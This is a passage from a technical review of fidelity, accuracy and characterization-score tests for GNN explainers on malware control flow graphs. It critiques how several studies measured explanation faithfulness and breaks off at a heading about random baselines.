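The test requires no retraining and no list of the correct edges, which nobody has for real malware. The tester does have to choose how to break ties, since saliency can give two redundant edges the same score of zero, and whether to keep blocks that lose all their edges. Papers often leave these choices out. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark on power grids, keeps every node and changes only the edge mask, while the consistency study defines one of its explanation subgraphs by the selected edges and the blocks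 they connect.

### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Let $p_i$ be the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for program $i$ on its whole graph. The probability versions of the two main measures are

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_i(G_i) - p_i(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_i(G_i) - p_i(S_i)\big].$$

Fidelity+ is the average drop when the explanation subgraph is removed. A high value suggests that the prediction depended on those edges. Fidelity− is the average drop when the rest of the graph is removed, and a low value suggests that the explanation subgraph is enough by itself.

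An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* that removing a subgraph may leave a prediction unchanged, even if the subgraph correlates strongly with it. In the earlier example of two redundant edges, each edge is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

The label versions only count whether the predicted class changes. With $\hat{y}_i(\cdot)$ as the predicted class and $\mathbb{1}$ as 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

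$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(G_i \setminus S_i) = \hat{y}_i(G_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(S_i) = \hat{y}_i(G_i)\big].$$

The consistency study gives formulas of the first kind, and Shokouhinejad and colleagues use the second kind in the mixture-of-experts paper, so the two papers' fidelity values are not on the same scale.

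Suppose a classifier gives one program these outputs, with 0.5 as the threshold for "malicious":

| Input | Probability of malware | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 0.95 | malicious |
| Rest graph | 0.40 | benign |
| Explanation subgraph | 0.80 | malicious |

In the probability version, Fidelity+ is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and Fidelity− is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. In the label version, Fidelity+ is 1 and Fidelity− is 0, the best possible result. The label version ignores the 0.15 drop in probability when only the explanation subgraph is kept, and the 0.40 probability that remains when it is removed.

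The label version also changes abruptly. If the rest graph had a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.40, the label version of Fidelity+ would fall from 1 to 0, while the probability version would fall from 0.55 to 0.44. The probability version has its own bias, because a drop cannot exceed the starting probability. A program that the classifier calls malicious with a probability of 0.55 can add at most 0.55 to the sum. A drop to 0.49 would change its label but add only 0.06.

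### Signs, true labels and swapped formulas

Fidelity− in the probability version can be negative. If the explanation subgraph in the example had a probability of 0.99, Fidelity− would be −0.04. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) treats negative values as desirable because the prediction has become stronger. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses absolute differences, which turn the same result into an error of 0.04. The absolute version makes more sense for measuring faithfulness. If the classifier gives the subgraph a higher probability than the whole program, the subgraph is missing some of the evidence that lowered the program's probability. Signed differences can also cancel, so errors of +0.3 and −0.3 on two programs would average to zero.

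*GInX-Eval* also measures fidelity against the true label rather than the predicted one. The choice makes no difference with two classes and absolute differences, but it matters with the twelve classes used by Herath and colleagues. Suppose the classifier assigns a Bagle sample to the wrong family and, after the deletion, to a different wrong family. The prediction has changed, but a measure that checks only whether the predicted label is correct records no change.

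Readers also have to check how each paper defines Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fidelity+ as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction and Fidelity− as the effect of removing it, which is the reverse of the usual assignment. Its combined score still increases with Fidelity+ and decreases with Fidelity−. Taken literally, these definitions would give a perfect explanation a score of zero.

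### Accuracy and the area under its curve

Accuracy on the explanation subgraph, which the consistency study calls explainer accuracy, is the share of programs that the classifier labels correctly when it receives only that subgraph:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(S_i(b)) = y_i\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the true label. Shokouhinejad and colleagues write that this should ideally come close to the classifier's own test accuracy, 94.74% in their case. That is a sensible target, but reaching it doesn't guarantee that the predictions match. The classifier could correct all of its original mistakes on the subgraphs and make an equal number of new ones. Accuracy would still be 94.74%, although about 10.5% of the labels had changed. An accuracy above the target would be a warning sign for the same reason, since a faithful explanation should reproduce the classifier's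 mistakes too.

To compare explainers with a single number, one can take the area under the accuracy curve. With budgets $b_1 < \dots < b_K$, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{b_K - b_1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(b_k) + \mathrm{Acc}(b_{k+1})}{2}\,(b_{k+1} - b_k).$$

Dividing by the width of the range turns the area into an average accuracy.

This average can hide differences at the budgets that matter. Suppose one explainer has accuracies of 0.50, 0.94 and 0.94 at kept fractions of 5%, 50% and 95%, and another has 0.80, 0.80 and 0.94. Their areas are nearly equal, at 0.830 and 0.835, but an analyst who reads only the top 5% of edges should clearly prefer the second explainer. Half of the range lies above a kept fraction of 50%, which means more than 33,000 edges for an average BODMAS program.

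Some software computes a different area under a similar name. The function `fidelity_curve_auc` in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, part of a widely used GNN library, integrates the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}}{1 - \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}}.$$

In the example above, the ratio is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. If the explanation subgraph were worse, with a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.80, Fidelity− would rise to 0.55 and the ratio to 1.22. A larger area of this kind therefore doesn't mean a better explanation.

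### The characterization score

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, proposed the characterization score to combine necessity and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{Char} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}}}.$$

The characterization score is the weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and one minus Fidelity−. Amara and colleagues restricted their study to node classification, where the model labels single nodes. The mixture-of-experts paper applies the score to whole programs, and the formula works unchanged.

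With equal weights, the example gives

$$\mathrm{Char} = \frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.85}{0.55 + 0.85} \approx 0.67.$$

With the label versions of fidelity the score is 1.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. For an explanation with a Fidelity+ of 0.05 and a Fidelity− of 0.01, the inputs are 0.05 and 0.99 (1 − Fidelity−). Their ordinary average is 0.52, but their harmonic mean, the characterization score, is only about 0.10. The score uses the harmonic mean so that an explanation that is sufficient but not necessary still scores low.

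Averaging the fidelities over programs before combining them removes that protection. For example, under the label version, a program whose explanation is necessary but insufficient has both fidelities equal to 1, and a program whose explanation is sufficient but unnecessary has both equal to 0. Each program's characterization score is 0. But Fidelity+ and Fidelity− both average 0.5 across the two programs, which gives a combined score of 0.5 even though neither explanation is both necessary and sufficient. The mixture-of-experts paper averages its fidelities over all programs before combining them, so its scores can be misleading in the same way. Computing the score for each program and then averaging would avoid the problem.

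### Why the budgets have to be equal

A larger explanation has an advantage on both Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. *FlowX* (2022) describes fidelity and sparsity as highly correlated, since sparser explanations tend to have lower Fidelity+ and higher Fidelity−. It compares methods only at similar sparsity levels.

A random ranking shows how large the advantage can be. Let $D(r)$ be the average change in the prediction after removing a fraction $r$ of the edges at random. If the test keeps a fraction $b$, a random ranking has an expected Fidelity+ of $D(b)$ and an expected Fidelity− of $D(1-b)$. Suppose that $D(0.05) = 0.02$ and $D(0.95) = 0.70$. The random ranking then has a characterization score of about 0.04 at a kept fraction of 5% and about 0.82 at 95%. The second score is well above the 0.67 of the worked example, although the ranking contains no information at either kept fraction.

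A node method and an edge method tested at the same percentage may leave the classifier with very different amounts of code, because they count different things. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, counts nodes and removes them by setting their features to zero, since deleting them would disturb the graph's structure too much. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* counts nodes and edges together. In an average BODMAS program, 5% is about 3,161 blocks or 3,302 edges, and those edges can touch up to 6,604 blocks.

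Some explainers don't let the tester choose the budget. Zorro, for example, returns a fixed selection without a ranking, so Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) couldn't control the size of its explanations in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explanations. A tester can cut the other explainers' selections to the same size as Zorro's, but this compares the methods at only one point on the curve.

*GStarX* (2022) builds the size of the explanation into the measure instead. It multiplies Fidelity+ by the share of the graph outside the explanation and Fidelity− by the share inside it, rescales both products to run from 0 to 1, and takes their harmonic mean. The worked example would score about 0.60 at a kept fraction of 5%. An empty explanation and the whole graph both score 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that an explanation is halfway to perfect. *GStarX* also reports each method's best result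 among eight sparsity levels, which suits a user who can tune the budget but does not compare the methods at the same size.

Even with the same explainer, a fixed percentage of edges can make the test harder on some graphs than on others. Five percent is about 3,302 edges in the average BODMAS graph and 759 in the average benign graph of the same study. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* warns that the same sparsity can affect different inputs differently, and calls it unfair to compare fidelity directly between inputs. Comparing explainers on the same programs is therefore safer than comparing one explainer's fidelity on malware with its fidelity on benign software.

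### Soft masks can pass without a ranking

The protocol deletes edges outright. Some implementations apply the explainer's soft mask instead, which can let an uninformative explanation score very well. For example, PyTorch Geometric computes Fidelity− by multiplying each message by its mask value $m$, and Fidelity+ by multiplying it by $1 - m$, without applying a cutoff to the mask.

Suppose an explainer gives every edge in the decoding program a score of 0.9. The "explanation" run then scales every message to 90% strength, and the "rest" run scales every message to 10%. If the malware probability is 0.95 on the original graph, 0.94 at 90% strength and 0.30 at 10%, then Fidelity+ is 0.65, Fidelity− is 0.01 and the characterization score is about 0.78. This is higher than the 0.67 from the worked example, even though the mask doesn't distinguish between edges.

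Rathee and colleagues make the same point about faithfulness in general. A uniform mask can score as highly faithful because it amounts to using the complete input as the explanation. They respond in two ways. For explanations that consist of nodes or edges, they keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the mask and average the results, under the names comprehensiveness for Fidelity+ and sufficiency for Fidelity−. (Despite its name, a low sufficiency value is the good one.) They also report the entropy of the mask after dividing its values by their sum:

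$$H(q) = -\sum_e q_e \log q_e, \qquad q_e = \frac{m_e}{\sum_{e'} m_{e'}}.$$

The earlier scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on the decoding loop have an entropy of 1.16. The maximum for four scores is $\log 4$, or 1.39, which occurs when they are all equal. Entropy measures how flat a mask is, but not whether the highest scores in a peaked mask are on the right edges.

Testing with fixed budgets exposes poor rankings. Rathee and colleagues turned movie reviews into graphs of words and tested GNNExplainer on a GCN, after converting its edge scores to node scores. Its average sufficiency was 0.56, meaning the selected words were far from enough to reproduce the prediction. Its average comprehensiveness was −0.01, meaning that removing those words made almost no difference. On the same task, plain gradients had a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.39. The test kept all the word features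 and used only the node masks. GNNExplainer learns those masks together with its feature explanations, and Rathee and colleagues conclude that it may not be appropriate to use one without the other.

*PowerGraph* uses a top-$k$ mask, a third option between soft masks and deletion, which sets the values outside the budget to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Two explainers with identical rankings can get different fidelities if one gives its top edges a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.6. To test the ranking alone, the kept edges should all have a weight of 1. The consistency study rebuilds the graph from the kept edges, so its accuracies don't depend on how an explainer scales its scores.

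### Random rankings and the majority class

A baseline is needed to tell whether a fidelity of 0.5 is good. The simplest one is a random ranking, run through the same protocol at the same budgets and preferably repeated many times. At a kept fraction of 50%, a random half and its complement are statistically alike, so the two fidelities have the same expected value $F$. Substituting $F$ for both gives an equal-weight characterization score of $2F(1-F)$, which can't exceed 0.5.

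The taxonomic survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* tested explainers against random edge scores at sparsity levels of 0.6 and 0.7, which keep 40% and 30% of the edges. Most methods beat the random scores, but some did worse on some datasets, including DeepLift, a method from ordinary neural networks that doesn't use the graph. The survey treats the overall result as evidence that the fidelity measures are correct. This evidence is weak, because measures that can distinguish many explainers from noise could still rank the explainers in the wrong order.

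Random rankings are especially necessary in malware tests because compiled programs can be highly redundant. If any one of ten copies of a routine is enough for the classifier, a random half of the edges will often preserve the prediction. The consistency study compares five explainers with one another and with RankFusion, but not with a random ranking. The mixture-of-experts paper applies one explainer to five versions of the model and also omits a random ranking.

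The class proportions set another baseline for accuracy on the explanation subgraph. The consistency study describes its data as balanced, but the data contain 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs. A classifier that labelled every subgraph malicious would be 80.8% accurate, so an accuracy of 80% is not evidence that the explainer works. If the classifier instead labelled every small subgraph benign, its accuracy would be 19.2%, and a rise from there to 80% could come entirely from a change in its default answer. In the mixture-of-experts paper, with 512 malicious and 319 benign programs, the majority share is about 62%. Reporting accuracy for each class separately, or averaging the two, would reveal such a default.

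An empty explanation is another useful baseline. Rathee and colleagues include one in a test of feature explanations on citation networks, where they replace the features outside the explanation with random values and record how often the prediction stays the same. On the PubMed network with a GCN, plain gradients scored 0.37, while the empty explanation, which randomizes every feature, scored 0.36. For control flow graphs, the equivalent is to remove all the edges and keep the blocks. A GCN can still use the code in each block, so its accuracy without edges may be high, and only the improvement over that accuracy can come from the edges.

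The measures may be unreliable even with baselines. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that Fidelity+ can rise as an explanation gets worse, possibly because of distribution shift.

### Top-edge selection and Greedy Edge-wise Composition

Step 4 of the protocol selects the highest-scoring edges regardless of where they are in the graph, which Shokouhinejad and colleagues call top-edge selection (TES). They object that TES often produces many disconnected pieces, while the original graphs are typically connected. A classifier trained on connected graphs may do badly on these pieces even if the explainer chose the right edges.

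Their alternative, Greedy Edge-wise Composition (GEC), grows one connected subgraph. It starts with the highest-scoring edge, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring remaining edge that touches a block already in the subgraph, until it reaches the budget.

To compare the two rules, let the decoding program continue after its loop. Block D calls the decoded code in E, E leads to F, which lists the user's files, and F leads to G, which encrypts them. The graph has seven edges, and an explainer has scored them as follows:

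| Edge | Score | Order under TES | Order under GEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| F to G | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| B to C | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| E to F | 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
| B to D | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| D to E | 0.2 | 6 | 4 |
| A to B | 0.1 | 7 | 7 |

With a budget of three edges, TES selects the two loop edges and the edge from F to G. GEC also selects the loop, but its third edge is the one from B to D, which scores only 0.3. The edge from F to G has the second-highest score, but GEC selects it sixth because it must first select the low-scoring edges in between.

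Suppose a second explainer also puts the two loop edges first, but ranks the edge from B to D third and the edge from F to G last. Under GEC, both explainers produce the same three-edge subgraph, so they get the same fidelity and accuracy even though they rank the encryption edge very differently. If the classifier gives the loop a probability of 0.70, with or without the edge from B to D, and the loop plus the encryption edge 0.95, the first explainer has the better ranking. TES reflects this with a Fidelity− of 0 for the first explainer and 0.25 for the second, while GEC gives both 0.25.

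TES can also be unfair to the first explainer. If the classifier gave that explainer's graph only 0.55 because it was in two pieces, the better ranking would have the worse Fidelity−, 0.40 compared with 0.25. The objection to TES is therefore reasonable, but a score under GEC reflects both the ranking and the connectivity rule, so a higher score doesn't show that the ranking is better.

GEC depends heavily on its starting edge. If the score of the edge from F to G rises from 0.80 to 0.91, GEC starts there and selects the edges from F to G, E to F and D to E. This subgraph shares no edges with the previous one. TES still selects the same three edges.

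GEC also prevents fragmentation in only one of the two test graphs. In the original example, removing the GEC subgraph separates A and B from the chain that runs from D to G. Removing the TES subgraph cuts off only C and G, leaving a connected path from A through B, D and E to F. The connectivity rule makes the input for Fidelity− more natural, but Fidelity+ may come from a more fragmented graph than with TES. Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe GEC subgraphs as "strongly connected", which in graph theory means that a directed path runs from every block to every other. GEC guarantees only that the blocks are connected if edge direction is ignored, and in the example control can't return from D to B.

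The number of blocks also differs. A connected subgraph with $k$ edges has at most $k + 1$ blocks, while $k$ scattered edges can touch as many as $2k$ blocks. At 5% of the edges in an average BODMAS graph, GEC would keep at most 3,303 blocks and TES up to 6,604. If the test drops the untouched blocks, TES may give the classifier twice as much code at the same edge budget.

Running random scores through both rules would help separate these effects. Random scores produce a random connected patch of the program under GEC and scattered edges under TES. If the patch does much better than the scattered edges, connectivity alone accounts for part of GEC's gain. Only the margin by which an explainer beats random scores under the same rule can be attributed to its ranking.

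## What have these tests found on malware graphs?

A handful of studies have run such tests on malware CFGs since 2022. Gradient methods tend to score highest and GNNExplainer near the bottom. It is less clear whether any of the rankings does much better than chance, and the answer depends on the data and on what each study compared.

### The programs and the classifiers

Herath and colleagues used YANCFG, the only dataset they could get that had both graphs and executables. They worked with 1,056 programs, split equally among eleven malware families and one benign class. The labels came from a majority vote of five antivirus scanners.

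The more recent studies covered here come from one group at the University of New Brunswick, which takes its malicious programs from the BODMAS and PMML collections and its benign ones from DikeDataset. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* that benign programs are scarce because copyright makes it hard to publish Windows system files and applications from app stores.

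| Study | Source and label | Programs | Average blocks | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herath and colleagues | YANCFG, malicious | 968 | at most 7,352 | at most 13,576 |
| | YANCFG, benign | 88 | at most 7,352 | at most 13,576 |
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues, consistency study | BODMAS, malicious | 1,117 | not given | not given |
| | PMML, malicious | 1,029 | not given | not given |
| | DikeDataset, benign | 510 | not given | not given |
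| Shokouhinejad and colleagues, mixture of experts | BODMAS, malicious | 122 | 63,226 | 66,034 |
| | PMML, malicious | 390 | 14,247 | 23,978 |
| | DikeDataset, benign | 319 | 9,059 | 15,171 |
| Higgins and colleagues | PMML, malicious | about 390 | not given | not given |
| | DikeDataset, benign | about 319 | not given | not given |

The counts in the last two rows are estimates. Higgins and colleagues give only the shares, 55% malicious and 45% benign, but their recall figures fit a test set of 78 malicious and 64 benign programs. Those numbers are a fifth of the mixture-of-experts paper's counts for PMML (390) and DikeDataset (319).

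In the mixture-of-experts data, the average malicious graph has about 25,900 blocks, nearly three times the benign average, so a classifier could use size as a shortcut. The BODMAS graphs are unusually sparse, with 1.04 edges per block compared with about 1.7 in the other two collections, which affects the deletion tests. Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe the group's dynamic graphs as generally connected. A connected graph of 63,226 blocks, the BODMAS average, needs at least 63,225 edges, which leaves only about 2,800 to spare, or 4.3% of the total. Deleting the top 5% must therefore break such a graph into pieces, whichever edges the explainer chose. In an average PMML graph, about 41% of the edges are spare.

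The classifiers are all reasonably accurate, but the accuracies mean different things because the class proportions vary so much:

| Study | Classifier | Accuracy | Always naming the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herath and colleagues | three-layer GCN, 12 classes | 98% | 8.3% |
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues, consistency study | three-layer GCN | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues, mixture of experts | best of five versions | 93.6% | about 62% |
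| Higgins and colleagues | three-layer GCN on whole CFGs | 90.1% | about 55% |

The consistency study also reports an F1 score of 96.82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught). On these data, a classifier that labeled every sample malicious would score about 89%.

### Which explainers rank highest

Herath and colleagues gave their GNN only the top-ranked 10% of each program's blocks, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded its classification accuracy at each step.

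| Explainer | Accuracy, top 10% of blocks | Accuracy, top 20% of blocks | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% | 0.80 |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.51 |
| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% | 0.48 |
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% | 0.49 |

CFGExplainer leads by a wide margin, but the classifier is still much less accurate on its explanations than on whole graphs, where it reaches 98%. Herath and colleagues call their measure comparable to the accuracy version of Fidelity−, which is the loss of accuracy when only the explanation remains. At the 20% budget, that loss is about 0.27 for CFGExplainer and about 0.81 for GNNExplainer. Herath and colleagues didn't run the opposite test, removing the top blocks, so it is unknown whether the classifier needed them.

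The averages combine families with very different results. With CFGExplainer's top 20% of blocks, the classifier recognised 96% of the Swizzor samples but only 45% of the Sdbot samples. With GNNExplainer's top 20%, it recognised none of the Lmir samples.

Two of the published accuracies for SubgraphX look wrong. For the Vundo family, the table lists 66.7% with the top 10% of blocks and 16.7% with the top 20%. Herath and colleagues write that CFGExplainer matched or beat the other explainers on every family, but its accuracy on Vundo at 10% is only 53.3%. They also write that SubgraphX averaged about 29% on eight named classes at the 20% budget, but the table gives 22%. Swapping the two Vundo entries would resolve both conflicts. SubgraphX's averages would then be about 11.7% and 23.7%, and the order of the explainers at each budget would not change.

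Some of CFGExplainer's lead may come from the set-up. It rescores the blocks after every cut, so it picks the final 20% from an already pruned graph, much like the one the classifier receives in the test, while PGExplainer ranks everything from the full graph. CFGExplainer's pruned graphs also keep the features of the removed blocks. If Herath and colleagues ran the test on those graphs, the classifier still received the instruction counts of every block at a budget of 20%, with most of the blocks isolated. The accuracies would then depend more on which connections were kept than on which code was kept.

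Herath and colleagues attribute the lead partly to training on many programs at once, which lets CFGExplainer learn patterns that a family shares. PGExplainer also trains on many programs but reached only 33.9%, so this can't be the whole reason. Herath and colleagues also say that blocks matter more to an analyst than edges do, but an analyst's preferences don't affect the GNN's accuracy.

None of the four explainers uses gradients of the output as its scores. In *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis*, also from 2022, Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues compared explainers on CFGs from a real-world malware dataset. Gradient-based methods did better than perturbation-based methods on fidelity and sparsity, and took less computation. The survey by Shokouhinejad and colleagues counts both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as perturbation-based. The difference in computation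 is unsurprising, but the gradient-based methods could easily have had worse fidelity.

In their 2025 consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues found the same order on a different dataset. The three gradient methods had the highest explainer accuracy, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer, both when the team selected edges by score alone (TES) and when it built a connected subgraph (GEC). Integrated gradients was the best single explainer. The gradient methods also had the highest Fidelity+ and the lowest Fidelity−, although the paper plots the fidelities only for GEC. It presents these results as curves with few numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are at the small budgets that an analyst would use.

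PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer in both the 2022 and the 2025 accuracy tests. Different groups ran these tests with different programs, features and budgets, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. The tests do not show why GNNExplainer does badly. Its masks depend on the size of the two penalties and the number of optimization steps, which the consistency study does not report. Even a sound method would rank edges poorly if its mask hadn't converged or if a heavy penalty had pushed the mask close to zero everywhere.

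The best method overall is also uncertain. Herath and colleagues left out the gradient methods, and the consistency study left out CFGExplainer and SubgraphX, so neither compares CFGExplainer with integrated gradients. The accuracies from the two studies can't be compared directly, because one study counts blocks and has twelve balanced classes, while the other counts edges and has two classes, one of which contains four-fifths of the programs.

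### Connected subgraphs and merged rankings

Every explainer in the consistency study had higher accuracy with GEC than with TES. GNNExplainer gained the most, with its accuracy nearly doubling at kept fractions below 90%. Shokouhinejad and colleagues regard this as evidence that GEC builds better explanations.

If GEC nearly doubled GNNExplainer's accuracy, the accuracy with TES was probably around 50% or lower, well below the 81% for calling every program malicious. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the GCN labelled between 38% and 62% of the malicious programs benign, assuming the test programs had the same class proportions as the full dataset. Scattered edges seem to have pushed its predictions towards "benign". Connected edges may have pushed them back, which could account for the whole gain even if GEC selected no better edges.

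The weakest ranking gained the most from GEC. This fits a connectivity rule that overrides the scores, which would help most when the scores are poor. If GEC worked mainly by revealing the quality of good rankings, the better explainers should have gained at least as much, unless they were already near the maximum score.

The second proposal in the consistency study, RankFusion, merges the rankings produced by integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. It had higher accuracy than either explainer at every budget, although Shokouhinejad and colleagues call the improvement over integrated gradients modest.

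When the two explainers disagree strongly, RankFusion follows the more accurate one. It is then compared with them on accuracy too. The paper doesn't describe using a separate set of programs to choose between the explainers. If the same programs were used for the choice and the comparison, RankFusion had a built-in advantage. With a disagreement threshold of zero, for example, it would copy the more accurate explainer at every budget and could never do worse than either.

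Suppose integrated gradients and guided backpropagation would both be 90% accurate at a budget of 20% on an unlimited supply of programs, but by chance they score 91% and 89% on the test programs. RankFusion follows integrated gradients on the disputed edges, so its score would include much of that chance gain, which would disappear on new programs. If Shokouhinejad and colleagues held out a fifth of their data, about 531 programs, one percentage point is only about five programs. Choosing the better explainer on one half of these programs and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove the problem. The choice of these two explainers out of five also relied on the earlier results, so it needs the same treatment.

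### One explainer on five models

The mixture-of-experts study holds the explainer fixed and varies the model. Shokouhinejad and colleagues trained five versions of their classifier, which differ in how they weight the six experts:

- one gives all experts equal weight;
- one gives every expert a weight from a softmax;
- one uses only the top expert;
- two use the top two experts, with and without a "load-balancing" term in training that encourages the router to use all the experts.

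Edge scores were computed with integrated gradients for all five models, and the label versions of fidelity were measured. The top-two model with load balancing had the highest characterization score at every budget, followed by the top-two model without it.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues conclude that routing-aware aggregation gives better explanations than uniform or softmax routing. But this compares different classifiers, not different ways of explaining the same classifier, so an improvement in fidelity could come from a better ranking of the edges or from a model whose output changes more readily when edges are removed.

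Imagine two models, each tested by deleting the top 10% of its edges and then a random 10%:

| | Labels changed by deleting top edges | Labels changed by deleting random edges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Model B | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

Model A has the higher Fidelity+, but most of it comes from the model's general sensitivity. The ranking for model B is more informative about which edges matter. The mixture-of-experts paper reports only the equivalent of the first column.

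General sensitivity can't fully explain the top-two model's results. A model that changes its answer after any deletion would also have a high Fidelity−, where lower is better, but the top-two model did well on the two measures combined. A more likely explanation is that it depends on fewer edges. Any sensible ranking would then find them easily, and the good scores would be due to the model itself. This might be a good reason to prefer that model in practice, but it wouldn't show that weighting the scores by the gates helped.

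Another complication is that the routing-aware scores ignore the router's switches between experts. If deleting edges makes the router switch experts and the switch changes the label, a top-two model's Fidelity+ rises because of a mechanism that its explanation leaves out.

The test set is also small. The recall figures are consistent with 97 malicious and 59 benign programs, 156 in all. The best model classified 146 of them correctly, the uniform model 144, and the best single-GNN baselines 139. If the fidelity scores cover the same 156 programs, one changed label shifts a score by 0.006, and a gap of a few hundredths between two curves represents only a handful of programs.

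Comparing several rankings of the top-two model's edges, with the model held fixed, would answer the question directly. The rankings could use the gate-weighted scores, the same scores with equal weights, integrated gradients on the final output, and random numbers. Because the classifier and programs would be the same for each, any difference in results would come from the ranking.

### Blocks and instructions

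Higgins and colleagues needed two models to produce explanations that point to single instructions. They first coarsened the CFG by merging connected blocks into "supernodes". They trained a GCN to classify the coarsened graphs, scored the edges with integrated gradients, and selected the highest-scoring edges until these covered 10% of the nodes. They then expanded the selected part into a graph with one node per instruction and discarded the rest of the program. Finally, they trained a new GCN to classify these smaller graphs and explained its classifications with integrated gradients, again with a budget of 10% of the nodes.

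The paper reports the label versions of fidelity for both levels. The table gives the results without coarsening and with the best-scoring coarsening setting, which used Kron reduction to shrink the graph to 75% of its size.

| Setting | Level | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coarsening | blocks | 0.621 | 0.106 | 0.724 |
| | instructions | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.087 |
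| Kron reduction | blocks | 0.675 | 0.083 | 0.770 |
| | instructions | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.057 |

With Kron reduction, deleting the explanation changed the label of about two-thirds of the programs at block level and about 3% at instruction level. This difference doesn't show that block explanations are faithful and instruction explanations are not, because the two deletions are too different. The block-level test removes the most important part of a whole program, while the instruction-level test removes a tenth of a graph that already consists only of important parts. If the selected blocks have average length, the deleted instructions make up about 1% of the program. The instruction-level GCN also has different weights and inputs from the block-level one. It takes a 201-value code for each instruction's operation, while the block-level GCN takes the summed 1,103-value encodings of all the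 instructions in a node.

In the Kron setting, the second GCN kept its answer for about 97% of the programs when the top-ranked 10% of instructions were removed, and for about 96% when only those instructions remained. The evidence may be so redundant that any tenth of it is enough, or the GCN may rely on something that survives both cuts, such as the general mix of operations. In either case, a test at this budget can barely distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Results in an appendix by Higgins and colleagues support this, since integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency generally performed alike at instruction level. At block level they often ranked in that order, though saliency sometimes came first under the other coarsening method.

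Higgins and colleagues regard the low score at instruction level as a good result. They argue that it would be a contradiction for a necessary and sufficient subgraph to contain a smaller part that is also necessary and sufficient. Their λ score therefore subtracts the instruction-level characterization score from the block-level one. For Kron reduction this gives 0.770 − 0.057 = 0.713, the highest λ in the study.

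The argument doesn't hold. Suppose an explanation contains the decoding loop and twenty other blocks, and the classifier's answer depends only on the loop. Removing the explanation changes the label and keeping only the explanation preserves it, but the same is true of the loop. The explanation is necessary and sufficient because it contains a smaller part that is. A method that found that part would get a worse λ score. An instruction-level explanation as good as the block-level one would lower λ to 0, while one with no effect on the label would raise it to 0.770. λ therefore doesn't measure whether the highlighted instructions are faithful. The instruction-level fidelities do, and they give little evidence that the instructions are faithful.

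The second GCN's accuracy is more encouraging. It classified 87.3% of the test programs correctly from the selected tenth of each Kron-reduced graph, compared with 88.0% for the first GCN with the complete reduced graphs. The selected parts therefore contain enough information to separate the two classes. But the second GCN learned from those parts, so its accuracy doesn't show that the first GCN used the same information. A random tenth of each graph might also be enough for a network trained on it.

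The evidence that mild coarsening helps is also weak. Fidelity+ rose from 0.621 to 0.675 with Kron reduction, but each setting has its own trained GCN, so this is another comparison between models. Higgins and colleagues score only the programs that the classifier got right, which leaves about 125 for each figure. With that many programs, a Fidelity+ of 0.675 has a standard error of about 0.04, not much less than the improvement of 0.054.

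Benign programs were also easier to explain than malicious ones. At block level without coarsening, the characterization score was 0.805 for benign programs and 0.587 for malicious ones. A classifier that tends to label damaged graphs "malicious" could produce part of this gap, because deletions would then change benign labels more often. Separate fidelities for each class would help to check this, but the paper gives only combined values.

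### Do the rankings beat chance?

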